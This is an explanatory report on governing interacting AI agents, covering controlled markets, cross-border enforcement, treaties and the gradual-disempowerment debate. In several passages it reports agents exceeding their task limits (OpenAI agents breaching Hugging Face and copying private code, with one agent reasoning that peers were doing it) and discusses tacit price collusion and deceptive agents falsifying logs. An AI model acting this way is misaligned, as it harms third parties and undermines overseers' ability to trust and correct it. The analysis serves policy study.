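The hypothesis is plausible but unproven. The Hugging Face incident gives it some support, but those agents came from one developer and were good at one kind of task. Agents from many companies would have to overcome mismatched formats, mistrust and errors that build up with each handover. The proposal doesn't depend on the hypothesis, since the same controls could address fraud, collusion and unstable prices.

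Tomašev and colleagues call these markets sandbox economies. Unlike the sandboxes that evaluators use for tests, they may host real business. An earlier paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), classifies them by whether someone designed them or they arose spontaneously, and by how easily transactions cross their boundary. It considers a spontaneous and highly permeable economy the default. The later paper wants designed markets with guarded boundaries, where:

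- each agent has an ID tied to a verified legal owner, and records of its actions go into a log that nobody can quietly alter;
- agents build reputations that resist manipulation, including by one owner posing as many;
- an agent deposits money before it takes on high-stakes work, and forfeits the deposit if it acts maliciously or negligently;
- fees make agents pay for costs they impose on others, such as filling a shared database with duplicates;
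- automatic brakes first slow trading or make it more expensive, and stop it completely only if the problem continues.

A market with registered agents and independent overseers would have much of what the financial tools need. The market would be the venue, the registered agents would resemble licensed members, and the overseers would act as the supervisor. The operator could also go further than competition law and forbid conduct that doesn't involve an agreement. For instance, it could require sellers to keep a price for a full day, or give sellers that cut their prices more visibility to customers.

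Deposits would be harder to use against tacit collusion. In the bearings example, restraint earns each supplier an extra 112.50 euros per round. If the operator has a 5 percent chance of detecting it in any round, the supplier must stand to lose at least 2,250 euros, or 20 rounds' worth of extra profit, to be deterred. The operator would also have to tell collusion from error, which researchers can't yet do reliably even in their own simulations.

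### Who would run the market and why agents would stay

The paper does not name an operator. An existing online marketplace could start soonest, since it already has sellers, buyers and rules, but it may have the wrong incentives. The two suppliers sell 60 units at the competitive price of 40 euros, for total sales of 2,400 euros, and 45 units at the collusive price of 55 euros, for 2,475 euros. An operator that takes 10 percent of sales would therefore earn slightly more if the suppliers colluded. Many marketplaces also sell their own products and could set rules that favour their own agents.

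An operator that is licensed and publicly supervised, like a stock exchange, would be easier to trust. This would require a law to create the licence, a supervisor with technical staff, and funding. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that licensed private auditors and insurers compete to check compliance. These firms could add expertise, but companies that choose their own auditor may prefer a lenient one.

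Tomašev and colleagues recognise the danger of concentrating so much control, because whoever runs the IDs, reputations and brakes can exclude a competitor or switch off a safeguard. They call this capture and want the operators to be kept accountable, but they don't say how. Splitting the functions among several bodies would make capture harder, but it would also slow emergency responses.

Keeping agents inside the market is at least as difficult. A sealed market would be safe but nearly useless to the manufacturer, which needs real bearings. Each opening that lets an agent buy goods or send a message also lets harm out. The paper calls this the leakage problem. It suggests having people verify consequential actions, but notes that agents could overwhelm them with requests. Safety checks also cost money, so a seller outside the market could charge less. The paper suggests that certified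 agents may be able to charge more, but they can do so only if buyers value the certificate.

In finance, a legal obligation seems to matter more than the venue. About half of American share trading now takes place away from the exchanges, but regulators can still see it because brokers need a licence and must report their trades wherever they make them. Companies need no similar licence to buy bearings, and requiring one for every company with a purchasing agent would be excessive. Banks could refuse payments for deals made outside an approved market, but they would see only the amount and the recipient, so they could not check how the agents had bargained.

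Public procurement may be the most practical place to begin. Governments buy through official platforms, can require sellers' agents to register and keep logs, and don't depend on sales commissions. They also have a direct interest in detecting when suppliers stop undercutting one another. However, a procurement market would cover only what public bodies buy, and the manufacturer's agent could still buy elsewhere.

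## Governing agents across borders

A manufacturer that buys outside an approved market may also buy from another country, where its own government has little power. Suppose the manufacturer is in Germany, the supplier in China and the bank in the United Kingdom, and the purchasing agent runs on an American company's model. The bearings arrive late again because the two agents read the date differently. The manufacturer wants to see the supplier's logs, stop the next order and recover its losses.

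| Step | Who can inspect the records | Who can order a stop | What a German judgment is worth there |
|---|---|---|---|
| The purchasing agent places the order | German authorities and courts | German authorities and courts | The manufacturer can enforce it directly |
| The sales agent accepts the order | Chinese authorities and courts | Chinese authorities and courts | A Chinese court may recognise it, but no treaty requires that |
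| The payment agent pays | British regulators and courts | British regulators and courts | British courts should generally enforce it under the Hague Judgments Convention |

European law claims a wider reach than the table suggests. The EU's AI Act can apply to a foreign company if people in the EU use its system's output, and the European Commission can fine foreign companies for a cartel that raises prices in Europe. But a German inspector has no right to enter an office in China. China's Data Security Law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without government approval. A fine works only if the company has assets in Europe or wants to keep selling there.

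A contract may therefore help the manufacturer more than any AI law. If the two companies agreed to arbitration, the manufacturer could ask a Chinese court to enforce the arbitrators' award under the New York Convention of 1958. Courts in the Convention's more than 170 member countries can refuse an award only on narrow grounds. However, arbitration only settles disputes between parties that agreed to it, so arbitrators couldn't halt thousands of agents run by parties with no such agreement, even if the agents' combined orders were making prices swing.

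An emergency would be even harder to handle. If a malicious instruction were spreading between the three agents, authorities in three countries might have to act within minutes, but no agreement on AI obliges them to warn one another.

### A treaty that is not yet in force

The most developed treaty on AI is the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* (2024), from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU. The treaty requires each party to assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must also monitor for harm throughout a system's life and give people an effective way to complain.

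The convention doesn't mention agents or interactions between AI systems, but its duties are broad enough to cover some interactions. In the earlier example of loan applicants' agents misleading a bank's credit agent, a party to the convention would have to address the resulting discrimination no matter how many systems had contributed. The duties don't extend as clearly to a high price for bearings, because the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) says the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI.

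The convention has other limits that matter for agents. Governments must apply it to public authorities, but for private companies they can either apply its main duties or take "other appropriate measures". The convention excludes national defence. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test whose agents escaped and reached patients' records would probably meet that condition. It is less clear whether the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents copied private code, would meet it.

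Under the Council of Europe's convention, each country must oversee its own compliance through an independent body. If two countries disagree about what the convention requires, they must negotiate or find another peaceful solution. The convention provides for no international inspector and sets no fines. Parties must exchange relevant information about AI risks, including risks that arise in research or in private companies. This exchange could help authorities that each hold part of the evidence about an incident.

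In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the EU had ratified the convention. It needs five ratifications to take effect, three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three because it isn't a member state. Once the requirement is met, the convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so even if four more signatories had ratified it the next day, it would not have applied before February 2027.

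In December 2026, the convention binds nobody in the bearings purchase. If it took effect, it would bind the EU, and would bind the United Kingdom once the UK ratified it. China has not signed it.

### Bodies that study and advise

The United Nations General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025 to deal with non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess existing research and publish reports that inform policy but do not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others, and the General Assembly scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can give orders to companies or governments. The resolution that set them up lists human oversight and compatibility between national approaches among the Dialogue's topics, but not interactions between AI systems. China takes part in the UN's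 work but not the Council of Europe's, so the Dialogue could eventually bring together all three countries in the example.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has non-binding principles for AI systems in general. It also collects voluntary reports from developers on how they follow the code of conduct that the G7 adopted in 2023 under the Hiroshima AI Process. The code mentions the risk that a model could copy itself or train other models, but it does not cover interactions between different companies' agents. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz see the Hiroshima process and the Council of Europe's convention as possible starting points, though they say new versions would need principles for multi-agent systems. The OECD has also proposed a common format for reporting AI incidents. If companies wrote such reports,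 the format would make those from Germany and the United Kingdom easier to combine.

National AI institutes have done more technical work on agents. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore, the EU and five others formed an international network in 2024. In 2025, some of them jointly tested whether agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud, and compared results across languages. They tested agents one at a time. A joint test of agents from several countries would be a natural next step, but the network can't compel companies to take part, and China's institutions are not members.

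The document closest to the subject is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting of researchers. Its companion report includes "multi-agent stability" among ten non-binding principles for managing the risks of agents. The report also describes multi-agent systems as an area of continuing research, so it has no agreed test for a government to write into law.

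### What the International AI Safety Report finds

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, comes closest to an international scientific consensus. More than 100 experts contributed under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. It concludes that agents pose heightened risks because people have fewer chances to step in before a failure causes harm. According to Reid and colleagues, this edition says much more about agents than the first and finds that interactions between them add risks.

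The report warns that errors in multi-agent systems can spread from one agent to another, but finds that evidence from systems in real use is limited. The Hugging Face incident five months later added a striking case, but it did not involve agents with different owners.

The report, which makes no policy recommendations, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is especially difficult for a treaty, because treaties are hard to change. An amendment to the Council of Europe's convention, for example, takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

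### The channel between Washington and Beijing

When American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss AI risk, the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). But that November, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Talks revived in 2026 after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

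At a summit in September 2026, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' announcements. The announcements are nearly identical, except that the American government calls the technology "super intelligence" and promises the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese government says "in November".

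Neither quoted passage mentions interacting systems, but Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese officials had discussed uncontrolled behaviour by agents, as well as cyberattacks by non-state groups. It adds that the White House text does not specify which agencies will run the channel, how it will work, or which incidents should trigger a message.

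Progress since then is hard to confirm. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes Bessent as saying in November that the two countries had established the dialogue and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models. It doesn't mention a completed round of talks. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as a proposal under development.

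Even a working incident channel between the US and China would depend on what each government knew. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests an agent's unauthorised access to websites in the other country as a likely trigger. He points out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then to agree on a threshold. The channel couldn't shorten delays inside a company, such as the weeks OpenAI took to recognise what its agents were doing before the Hugging Face breach.

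The channel would also only partly cover the bearings purchase. If the German manufacturer's agent broke into the Chinese supplier's systems, the incident might qualify because the underlying model would be American, but the logs would be in Germany, which has no part in the arrangement. If the agents only kept prices high, neither government would have a reason to use the channel.

### Why aviation rules are enforceable

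The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for international flights, doesn't license airlines or ground aircraft. A country may depart from one of its standards if it notifies the agency of the difference. An agency for AI agents modeled on ICAO, which Reid and colleagues' comparison with a flight from Sydney to Singapore might suggest, would have the same limits.

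National governments do most of the enforcing of international aviation rules. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each country controls its own airspace and can search a foreign aircraft when it lands or departs. A country has to recognise another's safety certificates only if the standards behind them are at least as strict as the international minimum. In May 2021, the American regulator found that Mexico's aviation authority fell short of the standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones until September 2023. The restriction gave Mexico a strong reason to fix the problem without any penalty from ICAO.

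The question for agents is whether governments have similar points of control.

| Control in aviation | Nearest equivalent for agents | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Each aircraft is registered in one country | An agent ID linked to a principal | No country has to issue one, and one company may run agents in twenty countries |
| A regulator certifies that the aircraft is safe to fly | A test of the agent before use | A new prompt or tool can change the agent the next day |
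| The aircraft needs permission to enter and land | Checks on payments, or on goods at customs | Agents can exchange messages and files without passing either |
| Inspectors can examine the aircraft on the ground | Access to the data centre that runs the model | Smaller models can run on an office computer |

Payments and data centres are the most promising points of control. Data centres are large, stay in one place and fall under the law of the country they are in, so a government could require those that run advanced models to keep logs or to cut off an agent on request. This wouldn't cover freely available models that companies run themselves. It would also give most of the power to the few countries that host large data centres and model developers.

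Customs checks could help with bearings, which have to cross a border, but these checks happen after the agents have made their deal. An inspector can tell whether a bearing meets a safety standard but can't tell from inspecting it whether the sales agents colluded on its price.

Companies that use AI agents also have less incentive to be careful than airlines do. An airline can't serve Singapore without Singapore's permission, and passengers can see a crash. A company whose agent buys carelessly from abroad usually gets the benefit while other people bear much of the risk, and nobody may notice a small overpayment. Governments would have to create the incentive, for example by letting only agents that meet a minimum standard sell to public bodies or use instant payments.

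Accident investigation might be the easiest part of aviation to copy. Under ICAO's rules, the country where a crash happens normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, can each appoint a representative who takes part and sees the relevant evidence. The purpose is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. A similar agreement for agents would have given Australia the right to help investigate how an OpenAI agent got into its government health portal. Countries would still have to decide which of them leads the investigation when a price swing or a chain of false invoices has no single location.

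### Shared standards without a central authority

Polycentric governance offers a way to start governing agents across borders without a treaty. Agents deal only with others that meet the same voluntary standards. Reid and colleagues describe agents finding suitable partners and checking that they comply, which in effect creates a small federation for a single deal. The name comes from research, closely associated with the political economist Elinor Ostrom, on how people govern shared resources through many overlapping centres of authority.

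The manufacturer and the Chinese supplier could use it as follows:

1. Each agent publishes the standards it follows and a certificate from an outside assessor.
2. The purchasing agent checks that the certificate is genuine and current, covers this version of the sales agent, and comes from an assessor the manufacturer trusts.
3. The sales agent does the same in return.
4. Both accept a common set of terms, which define "deadline" as the arrival date, require each company to keep its logs for a year, and send disputes to arbitration.
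5. If either check fails, the agents do not trade.

The arbitration clause is the most useful part across borders. It would turn a voluntary standard into an obligation that courts in more than 170 countries can enforce, provided the courts accept that the agents' agreement binds the agents' owners. Payment cards already work in a similar way. The card companies wrote a security standard for handling card data, and shops around the world follow it because their contracts for accepting cards require it.

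The registers and reputation systems this approach needs are still immature. Reid and colleagues expect people to build the first ones, but think agents may later write some of this infrastructure themselves.

Ostrom's research also suggests when self-government is likely to fail. The fisheries and irrigation systems that lasted generally had clear boundaries, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that grew with repeated offences. An open population of agents has no clear boundary, and a banned member may return under another name. Sellers could also choose the most lenient assessor, unless buyers refused that assessor's certificates.

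The larger weakness of polycentric governance is that members write standards for their own benefit. Buyers and sellers both want orders to arrive on time, so they have good reason to agree on what "deadline" means. Sellers have no such reason to adopt a rule against matching one another's high prices, and both sides might not care if their agents were exhausting a third company's water supply. Polycentric governance is therefore better suited to addressing miscoordination and fraud between members than collusion or harm to outsiders.

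### Whether to create a central authority

Supporters of a central authority can cite those outsiders in its favour. Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they identify gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close. A treaty-backed authority could demand logs from companies that would never volunteer them and compare reports from countries that each see only part of a problem.

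The most immediate obstacle is political. At the United Nations in September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The administration has since become more worried about AI incidents. Before the 2026 summit, however, Donald Trump still opposed new rules that might slow development, according to Arab48, while maintaining that American authorities could intervene when necessary. The accord he signed with six technology companies that month is voluntary. Policy researcher Aalok Mehta said in May that there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on AI governance, according to the Los Angeles Times.

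The argument for this resistance is reasonable, but it applies mainly to limits on how capable models may become. A binding limit helps only if rivals obey it too, and software is much harder to verify than missiles. Distrust is also mutual. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under Joe Biden, told the same newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. The former White House official Chris McGuire, quoted by VOA, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. However, neither country would give up much advantage by agreeing to identify agents that make large international payments, or to preserve logs after an incident.

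Another objection, which would remain even if relations between governments improved, is that a global body would concentrate power. Capture is already a danger in a controlled market, and it would be more serious in a global body. A body that could switch off agents anywhere could also cut off a dissident's communications. If it made a mistake or a government captured it, companies and hospitals that depended on agents would have no alternative.

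The aviation model partly addresses this, because ICAO sets standards and audits countries but leaves the power to stop an aircraft with national governments. An agency for agents could likewise define common IDs, log formats and incident reports without having the power to shut agents down. Large markets would still decide whose certificates counted, as the United States did with Mexico's, and small countries would mostly have to accept the result.

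Under voluntary standards, too, a single payment network or cloud company that ran the register everyone used could exclude anyone it chose. A small supplier in a third country would then have no government to complain to. A treaty could at least give that supplier a right of appeal.

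## Keeping human influence when every system works as intended

A supplier that loses its place on a register knows who is responsible, but people could also lose influence without anyone taking it from them. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent works perfectly for fifteen years. The company doesn't replace buyers who retire, because the agent gets better prices than they did. The supplier and the bank make the same choice about their own staff. Eventually, a director who wants to change the manufacturer's buying policy has no staff who could run purchasing during the change. There would be no accident, crime or disobedient model to investigate.

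### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this worry to whole societies. They contrast a slow loss of human influence with the sudden AI takeover that safety researchers more often discuss. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
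2. People keep these institutions in line in two ways. They steer them openly, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and the institutions also need their labour, thought and cooperation.
3. As AI replaces human work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Institutions already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
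5. Institutions affect one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others worse.
6. If several drift at once, people may permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to meet their basic needs.

In the economy, wages give people money to spend, and companies make what people will pay for. Workers can also quit or refuse to do something harmful. If AI agents do the work, companies no longer face that check from workers, and more of their sales may go to other automated companies.

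Culture has depended on people to create ideas, pass them on and decide which to keep, so an idea that badly harmed everyone who held it was unlikely to spread far. AI systems can now write, compose and keep people company, so ideas may spread because they suit the systems that produce them or because they hold attention.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that loses their cooperation struggles to function, so it has a reason to listen to them even between elections. Automating the civil service and security forces would weaken that reason by replacing people who might resign in protest or refuse to fire on a crowd with systems that would do neither.

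The fifth step is that the usual corrections might fail. People harmed by the economy can vote for redistribution, and people harmed by their government can strike or organise through the press. But if wages have shrunk, a strike costs employers little. If automated companies pay most of the taxes, the government has more reason to please those companies, which can also pay for lobbying and for the media that shape voters' opinions. Each domain would then be losing its power to correct the others at the same time as they needed correction.

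The argument depends heavily on the claim that institutions serve people because the institutions need them. No society has managed without human labour, so there is no direct test of this claim. Countries that live on oil revenue offer a partial one, since their governments depend less on taxing citizens. Many of these countries are undemocratic, but researchers disagree about whether oil is the cause. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners also receive generous public support in many countries although few of them work, but they vote, and younger workers expect to become pensioners. These cases suggest that strong institutions can survive some loss of economic need for people, but they don't show what would happen if almost nobody's work were needed.

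The final step, from lost influence to catastrophe, has the least support. People could have little say over an economy that still kept them comfortable. For a catastrophe, the systems that no longer depended on people would also have to stop providing for them, and people would have to be unable to reverse the change.

### An earlier story with no single culprit

Critch (2021) described a similar failure four years earlier in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" here means that many powerful AI systems compete and none dominates. In his main story, companies adopt software that automates management. Those that don't adopt it fall behind, and the automated companies increasingly trade with one another. They sell people many cheap goods, so it is hard to make a legal case against them. By the time people realise that the companies'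 aims have diverged from human survival, everyone depends on their facilities. The companies gradually use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch then gives other versions of the story. In one, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or decline. Each version ends the same way because competitive pressure drives the process regardless of who takes each step. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member.

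Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down particular systems might not be enough, and that people may also need to reduce the pressure to compete. He considers both kinds of intervention valuable. But the systems in his story arguably don't work as intended. The companies' real objectives come from opaque training that rewarded productive business practices, so critics can reasonably call the failure ordinary misalignment. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would apply even if every agent did what its owner wanted.

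### How quickly a small advantage adds up

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, illustrate the same pressure with a hundred fishing boats. A radio message warns of whales, and 90 boats turn back. The other ten carry on and return with a full catch, which gives the 90 a reason to ignore the next warning. Bariach and Law fear that well-behaved agents will be at a similar disadvantage without the norms, reputations and laws that restrain people. They use "unruly swarms" to mean populations whose behaviour nobody could predict by aligning each agent separately.

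How fast this happens depends on the size of the disadvantage. In a hypothetical industry, companies that keep people in charge of purchasing have 90 percent of sales, and fully automated companies have 10 percent. If the automated companies' sales grow by 10 percent a year relative to the others', they will have the majority after 24 years. If the difference is only 1 percent a year, it will take 221 years, which leaves plenty of time for a political response.

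Optimists can argue that the true figure is low, because respecting people's wishes about how to use wealth need not slow its creation. An automated company could invest as efficiently as any other and still pay its owners or a public fund. Keeping people informed enough to intervene is probably a bigger competitive disadvantage, though. A buyer who takes an hour to approve an order will lose deals to an agent that takes a second. The arithmetic also depends on a constant gap, which a law requiring every company to keep people involved would remove.

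### Insufficient or impossible

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026), Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence argues that alignment is a poor basis for safety even without competition. He makes three claims that are easy to confuse.

He first argues that alignment lacks a clear target because people disagree about values, their values change, and AI systems may help change them. He calls this last effect "performative target shift".

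The impossibility claim concerns cases where someone has specified a target. Checking whether a complex system meets that target for every possible input often takes more computation than is practical, and for sufficiently general programs no method can always give the answer. A finite number of tests can't certify behaviour over unlimited situations either. Großmann adds that even rare failures accumulate. A system that makes ten million decisions a day and errs once in a million makes ten errors a day.

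These results apply to the worst case, as he acknowledges, and narrow tasks may have solutions. They therefore rule out a general guarantee, which is less than his title suggests, since a model could behave well for decades without anyone proving that it would.

The claim of insufficiency is separate and would hold even if researchers solved alignment. Großmann cites work on software that predicts crime. Police sent to an area by the software observe more crime because they are there, and the new records lead the software to send more police. This can happen even if every record is accurate. He also points out that many institutions rely on the effort of filing a complaint or an application to limit how many they receive. Thousands of agents, each helping one person file a legitimate request, could overwhelm an office built for human applicants.

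Some of Großmann's other evidence is weaker. He cites the experiments in which teams of agents behaved worse than single agents, but concedes that none established that the agents were perfectly aligned at the start. His claim that alignment is insufficient also depends on how alignment is defined. If an aligned system is one whose effects are good for society, alignment is sufficient by definition. Großmann rejects that definition because it lets people relabel any bad outcome as misalignment afterwards. If alignment means that a model does what its developers and users intend, within set limits, his claim is much easier to accept, because two companies can intend things that together harm a third.

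The gradual disempowerment argument requires only that aligning individual AI systems is not enough to preserve human influence. If alignment were impossible, everyone would be worse off, including those who want to rely on institutions, because the institutions would have to work with systems that nobody could fully trust.

### Whether loyal systems would warn people

If AI systems really served their users, one would expect them to warn users who were losing control, so a story in which loyal agents stay silent would need to explain why. The manufacturer's agent could tell the directors that their company and its competitors were losing the ability to run purchasing, and that all of them would be better off agreeing to keep some trained buyers. Agents could draft such an agreement overnight and check that every company was keeping to it. People with a capable adviser might also understand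 politics better than most voters do now. On this view, anyone who solves alignment for one system can hand much of the remaining problem to that system.

This is a strong objection to the bleakest scenarios, because any disaster that also hurts the owners gives their agents a reason to prevent it. It is less persuasive when the person warned can't act without losing ground to rivals. A board might agree with the warning and still tell its agent to stop waiting for approval because rivals have stopped waiting, and the agent would be obeying its instructions. An agreement among the companies to keep waiting for approval might be illegal, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree on, so they might need a legislature to impose the rule instead.

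An agent's loyalty to its user also need not extend to everyone the user affects. The manufacturer's agent has no duty to warn the buyers whose jobs disappear. The buyers would need their own agents and some bargaining power for those agents to use.

### Whether politics can correct the drift

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He says their feedback loops only reinforce the danger, whereas people in real societies interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. He borrows the historian Roland's image of technology opening a door that people must still decide to walk through.

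The slow adoption of connected agents, which Reid and colleagues observed in mid-2026, strengthens this reply because it gives movements time to form. Agents also don't yet cooperate well in open settings. Ruan cites research on Moltbook, the social network for agents, in which they succeeded at only 6.7 percent of cooperative tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a related view, that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects people and institutions will continue to mediate. Großmann agrees about mediation but replies that institutions also adapt to new incentives, sometimes in harmful ways.

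Jedlička is right that the original scenario leaves out opposition, which makes it less likely to unfold exactly as described. He doesn't promise that opposition will succeed or be peaceful. His "social singularity" is a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI, and he thinks the most serious disruption may come from this as well as from the technology itself. Kulveit and colleagues could also reply that resistance has worked partly because employers needed workers and governments needed soldiers. Opposition could prevent the drift if it comes early, while they still need them, but it may come too late if people are comfortable until late in the process.

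### Whether deceptive models are the more urgent problem

Others accept that group effects matter but want to solve single-model alignment first. Every institution described so far relies on information from AI systems or their operators. A deceptive agent could falsify its logs, approve another agent's false claims, or tell a regulator that people were still in charge. Rules that assume honest agents might be useless if the agents lie, and honest agents could help improve poor rules. Deception could also cause a disaster within days, while gradual disempowerment would take years.

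A comment in the forum thread *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us* applies this reasoning to the attack on Hugging Face. The commenter thinks each agent cared more about its goal than about the law, and knows of no group dynamic that caused the attack. This explanation is incomplete, because the other agents' example apparently influenced one agent. Großmann quotes its recorded reasoning, in which it recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Still, an agent that reliably kept within its limits would have stopped regardless of what its peers did, so the incident is a reason to work on single models as well as on groups.

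Bariach and Law agree that aligning single models is essential and still unsolved, so the disagreement is mostly about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* says people could lose power even if developers prevent AI systems from scheming, which implies that success with single models would not solve this problem. Laws and public bodies also take years to build, which is a good reason to start on them now, alongside alignment research, even for someone who would give alignment most of the money.

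| Position | What it must assume | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People will gradually lose influence | Institutions serve people mainly because they need them, and laws can't replace that need | Governments that keep responding to voters after AI has taken over most work |
| Loyal AI systems will help people coordinate | People without power have such systems too, and can act on a warning | Companies that continue on a course their own agents advised against |
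| Politics will correct the drift | People object while their votes, labour and spending still matter | Opposition that grows for years without changing policy |
| Single-model alignment should come first | Society can build or repair its institutions quickly afterwards | Dependence on agents that becomes too costly to reverse before researchers solve alignment |

### Why no existing rule applies

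Most of the rules in earlier sections apply only after an identifiable event, such as the sale of a high-risk system, a model reaching a capability threshold, a serious incident or a loss that someone can claim for. Competition authorities mostly look for agreements between companies or overcharged customers, but the goods in Critch's story are cheap.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual disempowerment as an unintentional risk that arises from many agents, with no single agent or defining event behind it. The paper concludes that much of the response has to come downstream of the technology, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs. Those tasks belong to employment, tax and education ministries at least as much as to AI regulators.

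A few rules protect human involvement, but they apply to one system or decision at a time. Article 14 of the AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. EU data protection law gives individuals a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions made entirely by machines. A bank could comply with both by having an employee review each loan, even if its employees could no longer judge a loan without an AI agent's recommendation.

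The Council of Europe's convention comes closer, because it requires countries to address risks to democracy itself. But it isn't in force, and it doesn't specify how much influence people may lose before a government has to act.

### What governments could measure

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also suggest measuring AI's role in corporate decisions, widely consumed culture and lawmaking. There is no agreed measure of human influence yet, and the obvious candidates can all mislead.

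Income is the easiest to count. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 in wages. It then grows by 10 percent a year for 20 years, while the share paid in wages falls to 15 percent. Output reaches about 673 units and wages about 101, so workers earn two-thirds more, although their share has fallen by three-quarters. Someone who looked only at living standards would see a success. But the wage share is also an imperfect measure. It fell in the United States after 2000, long before companies used AI agents, and people who lose wages may gain dividends or public benefits. Counting all income that belongs to people wouldn't help, because AI systems can't legally own property, so the human share would be 100 percent even if agents made every decision about the money.

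Counting decisions has a similar flaw. If staff at the manufacturer approve all 5,000 of the agent's orders each month, people officially make every decision. The company could test how well staff review the orders by secretly planting 50 flawed ones. If staff catch only 10, the real rate of oversight is closer to 20 percent. If they caught 40 a year earlier, the company also knows that oversight is getting worse.

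Effective votes are harder to measure, because turnout is weak evidence of whether votes matter. Researchers can check whether policy follows changes in public opinion, but they already disagree about the results because rich and poor voters want the same thing on many issues. AI could add the problem Großmann describes. If AI systems shaped what voters wanted, policy might match public opinion perfectly because opinion had followed policy.

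The most practical test may be whether people can still do the work without AI agents. Once a year, the manufacturer could run purchasing for a week without its agents and record the delays and extra costs. A hospital or benefits office could do the same with a sample of cases. The results would show how dependent each organisation had become on its agents. But separate tests would miss a shared dependence, such as an industry-wide shortage of trained buyers.

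### What a rule could attach to a measure

A law can require a review even when no incident prompts one. For instance, it could let a benefits office delegate decisions to agents for three years, after which the permission would lapse unless the office had passed a take-back test. Officials would have to justify continued delegation by a fixed date, without anyone having to prove harm first.

The response could depend on the result. An office whose staff missed many planted errors might have to give them more time for each case. If most offices failed, the legislature could require them to train more staff or keep some work in human hands. A national fall in the wage share is too ambiguous to justify a ban, but it could trigger a public inquiry or larger payments to citizens, funded by taxes on automated companies.

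Kulveit and colleagues discuss stronger measures, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI ownership of assets, and taxes on income from AI to help people keep taking part. They also want faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that could argue for people's interests at the speed of other agents. Delegates might preserve people's influence without slowing everything down, but they would have to be honest, so alignment would still be necessary.

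Kulveit and colleagues admit that restrictions would often mean giving up some of AI's benefits, so companies and countries would be tempted to avoid them. Organisations could also game the measures. A company required to catch a set share of planted errors might plant only obvious ones, so an outside inspector would need to choose the errors.

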